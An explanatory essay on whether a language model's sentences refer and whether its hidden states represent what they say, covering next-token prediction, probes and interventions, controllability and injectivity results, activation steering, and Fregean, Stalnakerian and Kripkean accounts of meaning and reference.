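# Do a Language Model's Statements Refer to Anything, and Does the Model Represent What They Say?

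## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with some further training. A language model might print the false sentence "Lyon is the capital of France." Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a sentence, which no person wrote, is a claim about a city and a country or a string of characters that readers take for a claim.

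That disagreement combines four questions. Can the model output the sentence? Does some internal state of the model encode what the sentence says, so that someone examining the model could recover it? Do the words "Lyon" and "France" refer to a city and a country when a model prints them? Does the model treat the sentence as true, or as false, in its later computations? Answering yes to one of these does not settle the others. A photocopier, for example, can output the Lyon sentence without treating it as true.

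### From text to the next token

Models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every position in the text, using information from earlier positions, so the list at "capital" can depend on the "Lyon" three words before it. The list for one position at one layer is a *hidden state*. The *state space* is the space of all hidden states a layer could in principle hold, including those no text produces.

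At the last position, the model converts its final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking exp(z) for a token with score z and dividing it by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", the vocabulary holds only three tokens, and the scores (invented here) are 6 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and 1 for "Marseille". The probabilities are about 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. The program picks either the top-ranked token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. As Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, the probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end.

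The numbers inside the model that produce these scores start out random, and training adjusts them over billions of steps to make the model better at predicting the next token in real text. This task doesn't reward truth as such. "Paris" scores high after "The capital of France is" because people tend to write "Paris" there, and a model trained on text by people who wrote "Lyon" would score "Lyon" high for the same reason. Developers usually add a second round of training in which people rank the model's answers. As Millière and Buckner explain, this can reduce untruthful output, though how well it works depends heavily on the quality of the rankings.

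### Probes and interventions

A hidden state is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and nobody can tell what it encodes by looking at it. The simplest way to find out is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property off hidden states. To build one for the property "mentions a French city", a researcher collects sentences with and without the property, records the hidden state h that each produces, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for sentences with the property and negative for the rest. If the probe also correctly sorts sentences it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

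A model's output is a poor guide to what its hidden states encode. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed a picture to three models that accept images and text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a certain object. The answer holds one bit of information, but probes on the hidden states recovered nearly every feature of the scene that the researchers tested, at close to the maximum accuracy. These features included the colours and number of background objects, which no question had mentioned. The position of the target object was harder to recover. The paper also cites earlier work on text in which some layers may hold the true answer while the model prints a false one.

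But a system can encode information without using it. In the second part of their introduction, Millière and Buckner ask the reader to imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word. A probe can also learn the wrong property. If every false sentence in its training set happens to mention Lyon, the probe may learn to detect mentions of Lyon, and its score will look like success at detecting falsehood.

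Researchers who want evidence of use run *interventions*. The idea comes from the philosophy of causation. On one influential account, X causes Y if some possible change to X, with everything else held fixed, would change Y. In a language model, researchers change a hidden state. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a version that switches a property from its actual value to a counterfactual one. For example, a researcher might let the model process "Lyon is the capital of France", replace whatever in the hidden state encodes "Lyon" with what "Paris" would have put there, and check whether the model continues as though the text had said "Paris".

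Probing and intervention can disagree. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe confined to a single direction in state space was perfectly accurate at a key layer, and changing the state along that direction had the intended effect. In the other model, which the paper labels BAGEL und, a probe on the full hidden state was at least 99.9% accurate at every layer, and a single-direction probe was still informative, at 72.9%. Yet interventions along one or several directions did not produce the selective effect. A failed intervention doesn't prove that the information goes unused, because the model may use it along a direction nobody tried. But a high probe score by itself supports only the claim that the information is there. A state that carries information must meet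 further conditions to *represent* something, including that the system can get it wrong.

### Sense, referent, proposition

The *referent* of a word is the thing in the world that it stands for. When a person says "Lyon", the referent is a city on the Rhône. The German logician Gottlob Frege saw that meaning must include more than reference. "The evening star" and "the morning star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet somebody can learn something from "The evening star is the morning star" that they could not learn from "The evening star is the evening star". Frege said that the two expressions differ in *sense*, the way in which each presents its referent. Schüle retells Frege's comparison with a telescope trained on the moon. The moon is the referent, and the image inside the telescope, which anyone can look at, is the sense. The image on one observer's retina is a private idea, which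 is neither sense nor referent.

On Frege's account, "Lyon" in the Lyon sentence refers to Lyon, and "the capital of France" refers to Paris, even though the sentence is false. The sentence can mislead readers because they can grasp the sense of "the capital of France" without knowing which city it refers to.

Schüle then suggests that a model's internal vectors resemble Fregean senses, because they depend on context and combine into representations of sentences. He does not claim that they are exactly what Frege had in mind. He also suggests that the words of a model trained only on text do not refer directly to the world. This second claim is more contentious, because theories of names disagree about what makes a name refer.

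A *proposition* is what a sentence says, as distinct from its words. "Lyon is the capital of France" and "Lyon est la capitale de la France" express the same proposition. In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker models a proposition as the set of possible situations that are as the sentence describes. Philosophers usually speak of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. The Lyon proposition is then the set of worlds in which Lyon is the capital of France. There are many such worlds, since a French government could have settled there. On this account, the sentence is false simply because the actual world is not one of them.

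The picture is coarse, as Stalnaker knew. If "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" (old names for the evening and the morning star) both name Venus in every possible world, then "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in all of them and rules out none, yet people learned something when they discovered it. Stalnaker's solution is to include worlds where the words would have had other referents. Someone who thinks Hesperus and Phosphorus are two planets has not ruled out a world where the names belong to different bodies, and the sentence, understood this way, does rule it out. The simple picture is enough for the example of the capital of France.

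*Intentionality* means being about something. It has little to do with intending to act, and it differs from "intensionality" with an s, a logical feature of words and sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* ascribes it primarily to minds and mental states, and to words and pictures so far as people use them to convey what they think. This account is hard to apply to a model's sentences because it is not obvious that there is any thought behind them. Philosophers therefore dispute whether the aboutness of those sentences belongs to the model or comes from its readers.

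### Three readings of "admissible set"

The term "admissible set" also needs a definition. It comes from mathematics, where it usually means the options that satisfy a stated constraint, but writers on language models have not settled on a meaning for it. Whether the Lyon sentence falls within a model's admissible set depends on the constraint.

*Reachable outputs* are the tokens, texts or next-token probabilities that a fixed model can produce for some input. Which tokens are reachable depends on how the program picks them. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every token is reachable if the program samples at random without restrictions, though some may be extremely unlikely. If the program always picks the most probable token, a token is reachable only if some prompt makes it the most probable.

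*Reachable states* are the hidden states that prompts can produce in a fixed model. An intervention can push the model into a state that no prompt produces, and what the model does from there may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text.

A proposition is *admissible* if stated background facts or sources leave it open or, on a stricter standard, warrant it. Admissibility in this sense doesn't depend on what a model can compute. *From Liar Paradox to Incongruent Sets* (Singh and Parmar, 2025), a preprint by two private researchers, defines a set W of admissible interpretations, which contains every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the background facts. The content of a sentence S is its truth set T(S), the members of W that make S true. S is informative if T(S) is neither empty nor the whole of W.

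The idea is older and better established than the preprint. Stalnaker held in the 1970s that an asserted proposition should be true in some but not all of the possible worlds that the conversation leaves open. His reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Pragmatics* quotes, is that it is self-defeating to assert something that contradicts the shared assumptions, and redundant to assert something everyone already assumes.

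For example, Sider's *Stalnaker on Assertion* uses three worlds that differ in who teaches a philosophy course. Here, the three worlds differ in whether Paris, Lyon or Marseille is the capital of France. At first, the background facts leave all three open. Then a reliable source rules out Marseille, so W shrinks to two worlds.

| Sentence | Truth set with three worlds open | Truth set without Marseille |
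|---|---|---|
| Lyon is the capital | Lyon: informative | Lyon: informative |
| Marseille is the capital | Marseille: informative | Empty: contradicts the background |
| Lyon is not the capital | Paris, Marseille: informative | Paris: informative |
| The capital is Paris or Lyon | Paris, Lyon: informative | Paris, Lyon: the whole of W, so uninformative |

The four sentences in the table are worded as before, but the truth sets of the second and third have changed. "Lyon is not the capital" now has the same content as "Paris is the capital". "The capital is Paris or Lyon" has the same truth set as before but is no longer informative, because the background already guarantees it. When the background guarantees a proposition in this way, it *warrants* the proposition. "Lyon is the capital" is still open but not warranted. If another source rules out Lyon, W contains only the Paris world, the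 truth set of "Lyon is the capital" is empty, and no sentence about the capital is informative any longer.

Unlike truth, admissibility in this sense depends on the background. The Lyon sentence is admissible and informative while the Lyon world is open, even though it is false the whole time. If everyone in a conversation accepted it, they would rule out the Paris world, which is the actual one. Singh and Parmar say that their notion of informativeness involves no belief, justification or reliability. That makes it convenient for sentences from a language model, because one can work out their content without first deciding whether the model believes anything.

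The Lyon sentence can therefore be sayable, encoded and meaningful even though it is false. With the invented scores above, a random draw completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" about once in 56 tries, and a request for a common mistake about France could produce the sentence more reliably. A hidden state can encode which city the text named, and possibly also that the right answer is Paris. As English speakers use its words, the sentence has a truth set, the worlds where Lyon is the capital of France. None of this settles whether the model treats the sentence as false. Evidence on that would have to come from how the model uses the information, for instance from an intervention that changes its answers about France by changing the hidden state.

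## A token that can never rank first, and a hidden state that no prompt produces

A model's last layer can prevent a token from ever ranking first, whatever the prompt. A researcher who edits hidden states can also put a model into a state that no prompt produces. This section therefore uses "admissible" in two senses, for outputs and for hidden states that are reachable by prompting, and neither sense concerns truth.

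### Many scores from few numbers

A model gives token i the score wᵢ · x, where x is the model's final hidden state and wᵢ is the token's row in a table of weights W. Some models also add a constant bᵢ, the token's *bias*. The hidden state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. A model might have 49,152 tokens and only 4,096 numbers in x, so it cannot set all the scores independently. Researchers call this constraint the *softmax bottleneck*.

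In a small case, the bottleneck can shut a token out of first place altogether. Suppose a model has four tokens, hidden states of two numbers and no biases, and that the rows of W are c1 = (2, 0), c2 = (−1, 2), c3 = (−1, −2) and c4 = (0, 0.5). The scores at four hidden states are:

| Hidden state x | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | c1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | c2 |
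| (0, −1) | 0 | −2 | 2 | −0.5 | c3 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | c2 |

No other hidden state would help c4 either. The *convex hull* of c1, c2 and c3 is the triangle with those three corners, and c4 lies inside it, because

c4 = 1/3 c1 + 11/24 c2 + 5/24 c3.

The three fractions are positive and add up to 1, so c4 is a weighted average of the other rows. Multiplying both sides by x gives

c4 · x = 1/3 (c1 · x) + 11/24 (c2 · x) + 5/24 (c3 · x).

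So the score of c4 is the same weighted average of the other three scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. It can equal the largest only if all three are equal, which happens here only at x = (0, 0), where every token scores 0. The same argument works for any number of tokens and dimensions. Without biases, a token whose row lies inside the convex hull of the others can never outscore them all.

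The probability of c4 peaks at about 26%, at a hidden state near (0.03, 0.20) where c2 has about 34%. Random sampling would therefore still print c4 fairly often, but greedy decoding (always taking the top token) never would.

The proof fails when tokens have biases. If c4 has a bias of 1 and the other tokens have none, c4 ranks first at x = (0, 0). In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) therefore searched directly, for each token, for a hidden state x at which it outscored every other token, biases included. Where a quick search failed, they used an exact method that either finds such an x or proves that there is none within generous bounds, in which case they called the token *unargmaxable*. They also explain how the bottleneck makes some rankings impossible. With four tokens and two dimensions, only 12 of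 the 24 possible orders can occur, and changing the weights only changes which 12.

Earlier work on small language models had found tokens that can never rank first. Grivas and colleagues tested 150 public models, of which 7 were language models such as BERT and GPT-2 and 143 were translation models. None of the language models had such a token, but 13 translation models did, all from one family with biases and 512-number hidden states. The tokens were rare, mostly single characters and strings of odd symbols. Only two were word stems, including "erecti", which came from misspelled or unusual clinical words. The tests covered only greedy decoding, whereas translation programs more often keep several candidate texts at once.

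Tokens that can never rank first are rare because a token's output vector is unlikely to lie inside the convex hull of the others when the vectors have many dimensions. With 10,000 tokens and random weights, Grivas and colleagues expected no such tokens once hidden states had more than about 30 dimensions.

A model whose hidden states have few dimensions cannot match every set of next-token probabilities that real text might require. But Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that this bottleneck need not limit the top token. With freely chosen weights, two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability, as closely as anyone likes, however large the vocabulary. Suppose the rows of W are spread around a circle, so that none lies inside the hull of the rest. A hidden state that points at one row ranks that token first, and lengthening the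 hidden state from zero raises the token's probability from an even share towards 1. Godey and Artzi also cite a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that extends the point to the probabilities of several of the most likely tokens.

Training may not find those weights, however. Godey and Artzi trained a model with 576-number hidden states on an invented language in which each text repeats a single token. Weights that solve the task exist for any vocabulary size, but with the largest vocabularies, training did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. They attribute this to the training signal, which has one number per token but must pass back through the same narrow layer. In five families of real models, 95–99% of the signal's magnitude was lost there. Knowing what some possible weights could do therefore tells us little about what a trained model can print. We have to examine the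 actual weights, as Grivas and colleagues did, and even their test shows only whether a suitable x exists somewhere in state space, not whether any prompt produces it.

### What a prompt can make a model print

In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, the *reachable set* is the set of outputs that some input can produce from a given starting point.

Under random sampling, this set can be uselessly large, since it contains every string. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, deal with this by counting only sentences above some threshold of probability, and by singling out the meaningful ones. They let I stand for all the sentence segments on the Internet, and σ(I) for everything one can make by combining, completing and cutting them. A set of complete sentences is meaningful if it falls within σ(I). The segments have to be longer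 than single tokens, since otherwise every string would qualify. Meaningful sentences don't have to be true or even sensible, so "Lyon is the capital of France" is one of them. (The paper also defines a meaning, as a class of equivalent sentences, and holds that something outside the text has to settle which sentences are equivalent.)

Soatto and colleagues call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to produce it. They argue that well-trained chatbots are controllable. But they assume that each meaningful sentence has some input that leads to it, which is already most of the conclusion, and there are far too many inputs to check them all.

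Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) argue in *What's the Magic Word?* that the restriction to meaningful sentences makes these results hard to use, and they allow any string as a prompt. They fix a piece of text, such as "The capital of France is", and ask which next tokens can rank first when a short prompt is added before it. They took their fixed texts from Wikitext, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, and used search algorithms to look for prompts of up to 10 tokens.

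With Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, the search made the token that really came next rank first in over 97% of cases. It succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that the model had ranked as most likely. For target tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, it succeeded 46.43% of the time with Falcon-7b, and prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens rank first. These are old models, and the figures are lower bounds, because a prompt that works may exist even when the search doesn't find one.

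Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a prompt can change the output of a single attention layer (the component that lets one position in a text draw on others). If the fixed text moves the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The distance a prompt can correct grows in proportion to k. The proof does not extend to a whole model.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, instead measure a property of whole answers, such as how formal a story is on a scale from 0 to 1. A value is reachable from a given opening if some input leads to it. The model is controllable over a set of values if it can reach them from every opening or, in the version they estimate, from at least a stated share of openings. Prompts are strings, which can be listed and numbered, so they cannot cover every point on a continuous scale. They therefore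 count a value as reached if an answer comes within a chosen margin of it.

Their guarantee comes from sampling. Divide the scale into N bins and draw m answers using random inputs. If a bin has probability p, all m draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any such bin is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough that

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and the theorem also asks for at least N draws. With 10 bins and both p and δ set at 0.05, 104 draws are enough. Bins with a probability below p may go unnoticed, however. A value that only one strange prompt can produce would look unreachable here, though a search like that of Bhargava and colleagues might find it.

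In the formality experiment, the team tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on conversations of up to five turns, with feedback after each attempt. Without worked examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the whole scale from at least 90% of openings. With five examples, only Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, by the fifth turn. Larger Qwen models covered more of the scale, but in a test with one turn and no examples, even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with a third for random answers. The guarantees hold only for the inputs, openings and formality scorer that the team chose.

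The work on single tokens is more relevant to the Lyon sentence. If adding a few tokens to a prompt can make almost half of a random selection of tokens rank first, then a model that has been made to print "Lyon" after "The capital of France is" gives only weak evidence about whether it treats the sentence as true. Its hidden states may provide better evidence.

### Every prompt gets its own hidden state

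A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last position, even though several of a model's components are not injective on their own. "Almost surely" means with probability 1, given that the model's weights start from random values.

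The proof begins with two different prompts and the squared distance between their hidden states. This distance depends on the model's weights, and it is zero exactly when the two states are the same. If the model's components are smooth enough, the distance is a *real-analytic* function of the weights, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set with no volume, just as x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area. So unless the distance is zero for all weights, random starting weights have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same hidden state.

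It remains to show that the distance isn't zero everywhere, and one example is enough. If the prompts end in different tokens, one can choose weights that pass the last token's numbers through unchanged. If they differ only earlier, one can choose weights that make the last position copy from the first place where they differ. Either way, the two states differ. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the argument covers all pairs at once.

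The theorem still holds after any finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent. Each step is a smooth change of the weights that can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but, outside a set of no volume, cannot flatten it. So if the weights had no chance of landing on the collision set before a step, they have none afterwards. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same input numbers.

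Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, and compared about 5 billion pairs of final-position states. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance between the two states was under 0.000001, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. They then took the 10 prompts with the closest states, extended each with every token in the vocabulary and compared the results. They again found no collisions, in over 343 billion pairs per model by the paper's count.

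The theorem is about exact numbers, but computers round them. Developers often round further by *quantizing* a model, which means storing its weights with only 8 or 4 bits each. The proof doesn't cover this rounding, but the team found no collisions in the quantized models it tested, and where it compared versions of the same model, the smallest distances grew with quantization.

Still, the theorem can't be true of every prompt on a real machine. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a state, though nobody is likely to come across such a pair by accident.

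Since hidden states identify prompts, the text can be recovered from the states. The paper's algorithm, SIPIT, uses the hidden state at every position in one layer. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the recorded states come from the prompt "a b". SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" separately, and only "a" reproduces the first recorded state. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" reproduces the second. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V attempts, whereas testing every possible prompt could take V^T. In trials with GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long and some made of random tokens, in 28 seconds on average. The state at the last position alone also identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it for later work.

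### Why a unique hidden state is not a representation

The model's state after "Lyon is the capital of France" is therefore different from its state after any other prompt, at least with exact arithmetic. A distinct state is not enough to show that the model represents what the sentence says, just as an ISBN identifies one edition of a novel without describing its plot. The theorem also holds before training, so a model with random weights, which has never processed a word about France, gives the Lyon sentence its own state too. If that were enough for representation, a random network would represent every sentence in every language, and every string of gibberish.

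If every sentence has its own state, some rule must also separate the states of true sentences from those of false ones. The rule could be a list of all the states, with each marked "true" or "false". Whoever wrote the list would have to know facts such as the capital of France, but the model would not have to know them.

Nikolaou and colleagues say that when a probe fails, the information isn't missing. That is true of information the text determines, so a successful probe is interesting only if it shows more than the information's presence. A probe that computes a weighted sum is far more restricted than a lookup table of every state. If it sorts new sentences correctly, the model's states must be arranged in a way that injectivity doesn't guarantee. Injectivity also allows two states to differ by so little, say 0.001, that no later computation treats them differently. Representation further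 requires that the model use the information and that error be possible, and these conditions are easier to test on board games and taxi routes.

### States that no prompt produces

Many interventions use *activation steering*, in which researchers add the same vector v to a model's hidden states at every position. They usually compute v by averaging the hidden states for prompts with some property, such as mentioning Paris, and subtracting the average for prompts without it, such as ones that mention Lyon.

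Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether any ordinary prompt would have produced the altered state. A function is *surjective* onto a space if it reaches every point in it. Prompts miss almost all of the state space, because the space is continuous and there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length. But v comes from the model's own hidden states, so adding it could conceivably produce the state of another prompt.

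Mishra and colleagues prove that adding v, the difference between two average hidden states, almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces, provided that each average covers at least two prompts. As a toy example, suppose hidden states were single numbers, and two prompts about Paris gave 1 and 4, while two about Lyon gave 0 and 2. The averages are 2.5 and 1, so v is 1.5. Adding it to the Lyon states gives 1.5 and 3.5, which none of the four prompts produces. Without averaging, if we used only the Paris prompt that gave 4 and the Lyon prompt that gave 2, v would be 2, and adding it to the Lyon state would give exactly the Paris state.

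As in the earlier proof, the distance between the altered state and any given prompt's state is a real-analytic function of the weights, and one example shows that it isn't zero everywhere. A further theorem shows that even if someone chooses v so that the altered state matches another prompt's state at one position, the two states almost surely differ at the next.

The team tested this on three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with two steering vectors and ten prompts for each. SIPIT recovered the prompts from unaltered states, but it failed at the first token from steered states, for every model and prompt. When the team made it accept the nearest token anyway, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, which the model then answered as it would without steering. So the steered states were far from every candidate, but closest to the prompt they had started from. SIPIT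 only searches prompts of the same length as the original, so the team also tried longer ones, with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour placed before the request. Adding examples moved the states further from the steered ones, even when it brought the answers closer to the steered answers.

This last finding limits what the theorem shows. Even when no prompt can produce a particular hidden state, a prompt may still produce the same words through different states. The proof by Mishra and colleagues is about hidden states, though they sometimes write as if no prompt could produce the steered behaviour.

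The proof also covers only exact matches. A state that differs from some prompt's state by a billionth counts as unreachable, though the model would give almost the same probabilities from either. By that standard, nearly any change to a hidden state is unnatural, including a harmless rounding error. The paper leaves near matches to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover quantized models, though a test on a model with 4-bit weights gave the same result. The measured distances are therefore better evidence than the theorem that steering puts a model in an unusual state, but they come from a few small models.

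The same worry applies to interventions that use only natural states, such as replacing the middle-layer state at "Lyon" with the one that "Paris" produces there. A prompt can produce the new state by itself, but the states at the following words still come from a text that began with "Lyon". The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues therefore implies that almost surely no prompt produces the whole sequence of states.

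Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a device that moves a muscle by stimulating it from outside. The device shows that the muscle can move, and perhaps which nerve leads to it, but not how the person normally moves it. Similarly, a successful intervention shows that changing the hidden state can change the output, but not whether the model uses the same feature when it processes ordinary text. This applies to steering along truth directions as much as to any other kind. The evidence that the model normally uses the feature is stronger if the change is no larger than the differences between the hidden states of ordinary prompts, and if those differences already predict the model's output without intervention.

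## A generated sentence about Peano: do the model's words refer?

Suppose a language model prints "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Kurt Gödel proved it, so the sentence is false if the model's word "Peano" refers to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two other cases. In the first, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, ants crawling through sand happen to trace much the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, although a passer-by could read their trail as English. In the second, a student called Luke texts the sentence, and he has said something false about Peano.

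"Admissible" here applies to propositions, so background facts can leave open or rule out what the model's sentence says only if the sentence expresses a proposition. If the sentence is like the message, "Peano" refers to Peano, and the sentence's truth set contains the worlds in which Peano proved incompleteness. If it is like the trail, it is a mere pattern and has no truth set until a reader supplies one. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the words refer, and set aside whether the model itself can refer to Peano as a person can.

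### The objection from form

*Climbing towards NLU* (Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, 2020) illustrates the best-known objection with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable. It can't see the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

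Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between forms, such as strings of letters, and what people use those forms to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because it receives only forms, and forms don't determine what they stand for.

The argument depends on the claim that form doesn't determine reference. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) offers a case that supports this claim, in which a community speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights as a model trained on English, and it would print the same sentences.

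The end of the octopus story is less convincing. Today's chatbots can produce sensible advice about bears, because people have written a lot about bears. But this doesn't refute the claim about form, since the same string of letters would be about something else in English*.

The stronger objection that unlabelled text teaches a model nothing about meaning is harder to defend. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points to early systems that represented each word as a list of numbers. The step from "man" to "woman" had roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", though nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. Patterns in text can therefore reveal how the meanings of words relate to each other, but whether they can reveal how words relate to things is a separate question.

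Bender and Koller's conclusion is also about what a model can learn. As Mandelkern and Linzen point out, a model's words might refer to things even if the model never learns what they refer to.

### How a name reaches its bearer

A name can refer to someone even when the speaker's only belief about that person is true of someone else. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article crediting Peano with the incompleteness proof, and that he knows nothing else about him. The person who fits Luke's belief is Gödel. On an older view in philosophy, a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer, which implies that Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel and that Luke's message is true. But the message is false, so the word must refer to Peano, even though Luke couldn't tell him apart from Gödel.

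Mandelkern and Linzen argue that even a more modest belief, such as that people in Peano's day called him "Peano", doesn't explain why Luke's word refers to him. They borrow this reply from Saul Kripke, whose *Naming and Necessity* helped to discredit the older view. If both men's contemporaries had called them "Georg Kreisel", and later writers had given them the names we use now, Luke's "Peano" would still refer to Peano.

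Kripke's alternative is that a name refers through a chain of use. Somebody names a child, people who were there pass the name on to others, and it eventually reaches whoever wrote Luke's article and then Luke. The chain leads back to Peano, so Luke's word refers to Peano whatever Luke believes. Kripke presented this as a picture rather than a complete theory, and the origins of real names are often messier.

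Putnam made a similar argument about words for substances. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because that is the liquid each community has been using the word for. The view that reference depends partly on such facts outside the speaker's mind is called *semantic externalism*.

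Externalists can therefore accept the point about English*. Two models with identical weights could print the same word and refer to different things, just as people on Earth and Twin Earth refer to different things when they say "water".

Reference can also depend on *deference*, meaning reliance on people who know more. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when that person says it. According to Putnam, this is because ordinary speakers use the word for whatever tree experts use it for.

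Suppose a model trains on the sentence that Luke read, then prints that Peano proved incompleteness. Luke could refer to Peano without true beliefs about him or any contact with him, so the model's lack of these doesn't prevent its "Peano" from referring. People wrote "Peano" in the training text to refer to Peano, so the text is more than bare form. If the model's use of the name continues the chain in the right way, its "Peano" refers to Peano.

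The argument depends on that "if", and Mandelkern and Linzen say that they cannot settle it. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they describe the condition as belonging to a linguistic community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano. In both versions, the main evidence that models meet the condition is that they converse in apparently ordinary ways. This evidence is weak because, as in the ants example, words can look right without a suitable history. But a model's fluency is at least not accidental, since it comes from text that people wrote.

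Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it well and one day writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. They expect most people would say that he has referred to Peano. The case shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. It is less helpful for models, because Izzy is human and readers will assume that he means something by what he writes.

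### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from, and a model may not meet this condition. If a man hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he doesn't meet the condition, and his "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor.

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish two versions of the requirement. On the thick version, speakers must intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, which Luke's case has already refuted. On the thin version, they must intend the word to refer to whatever its history in their community determines. Small children use names successfully but can't explain what a speech community is, so the thin intention must be implicit. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even that intention.

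Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the model's words do not refer. They hold that words have literal meaning on an occasion only if they are used with certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions. They conclude that everything a model prints is meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise mainly with cases of ambiguous words. In one example, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes that she means one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention fixes the meaning of "bat", even when her listeners reasonably interpret it differently.

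They then argue more generally that any string of letters could mean anything under some convention, so something has to tie an utterance to one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car in British English. Which meaning it has depends on the variety the speaker intends to speak. But intention isn't enough by itself. Someone in Toronto can't use "boot" to mean the trunk of a car if nobody there could be expected to understand.

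Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow implicit intentions as well as explicit ones, so the first premise is easier to satisfy than it may seem. Sita has the intention she needs if her thought contains her concept of the animal and leads her to say "bat". Someone like Luke defers to a web page simply because he acquired a concept of Peano by reading it, and that concept now explains his use of the name.

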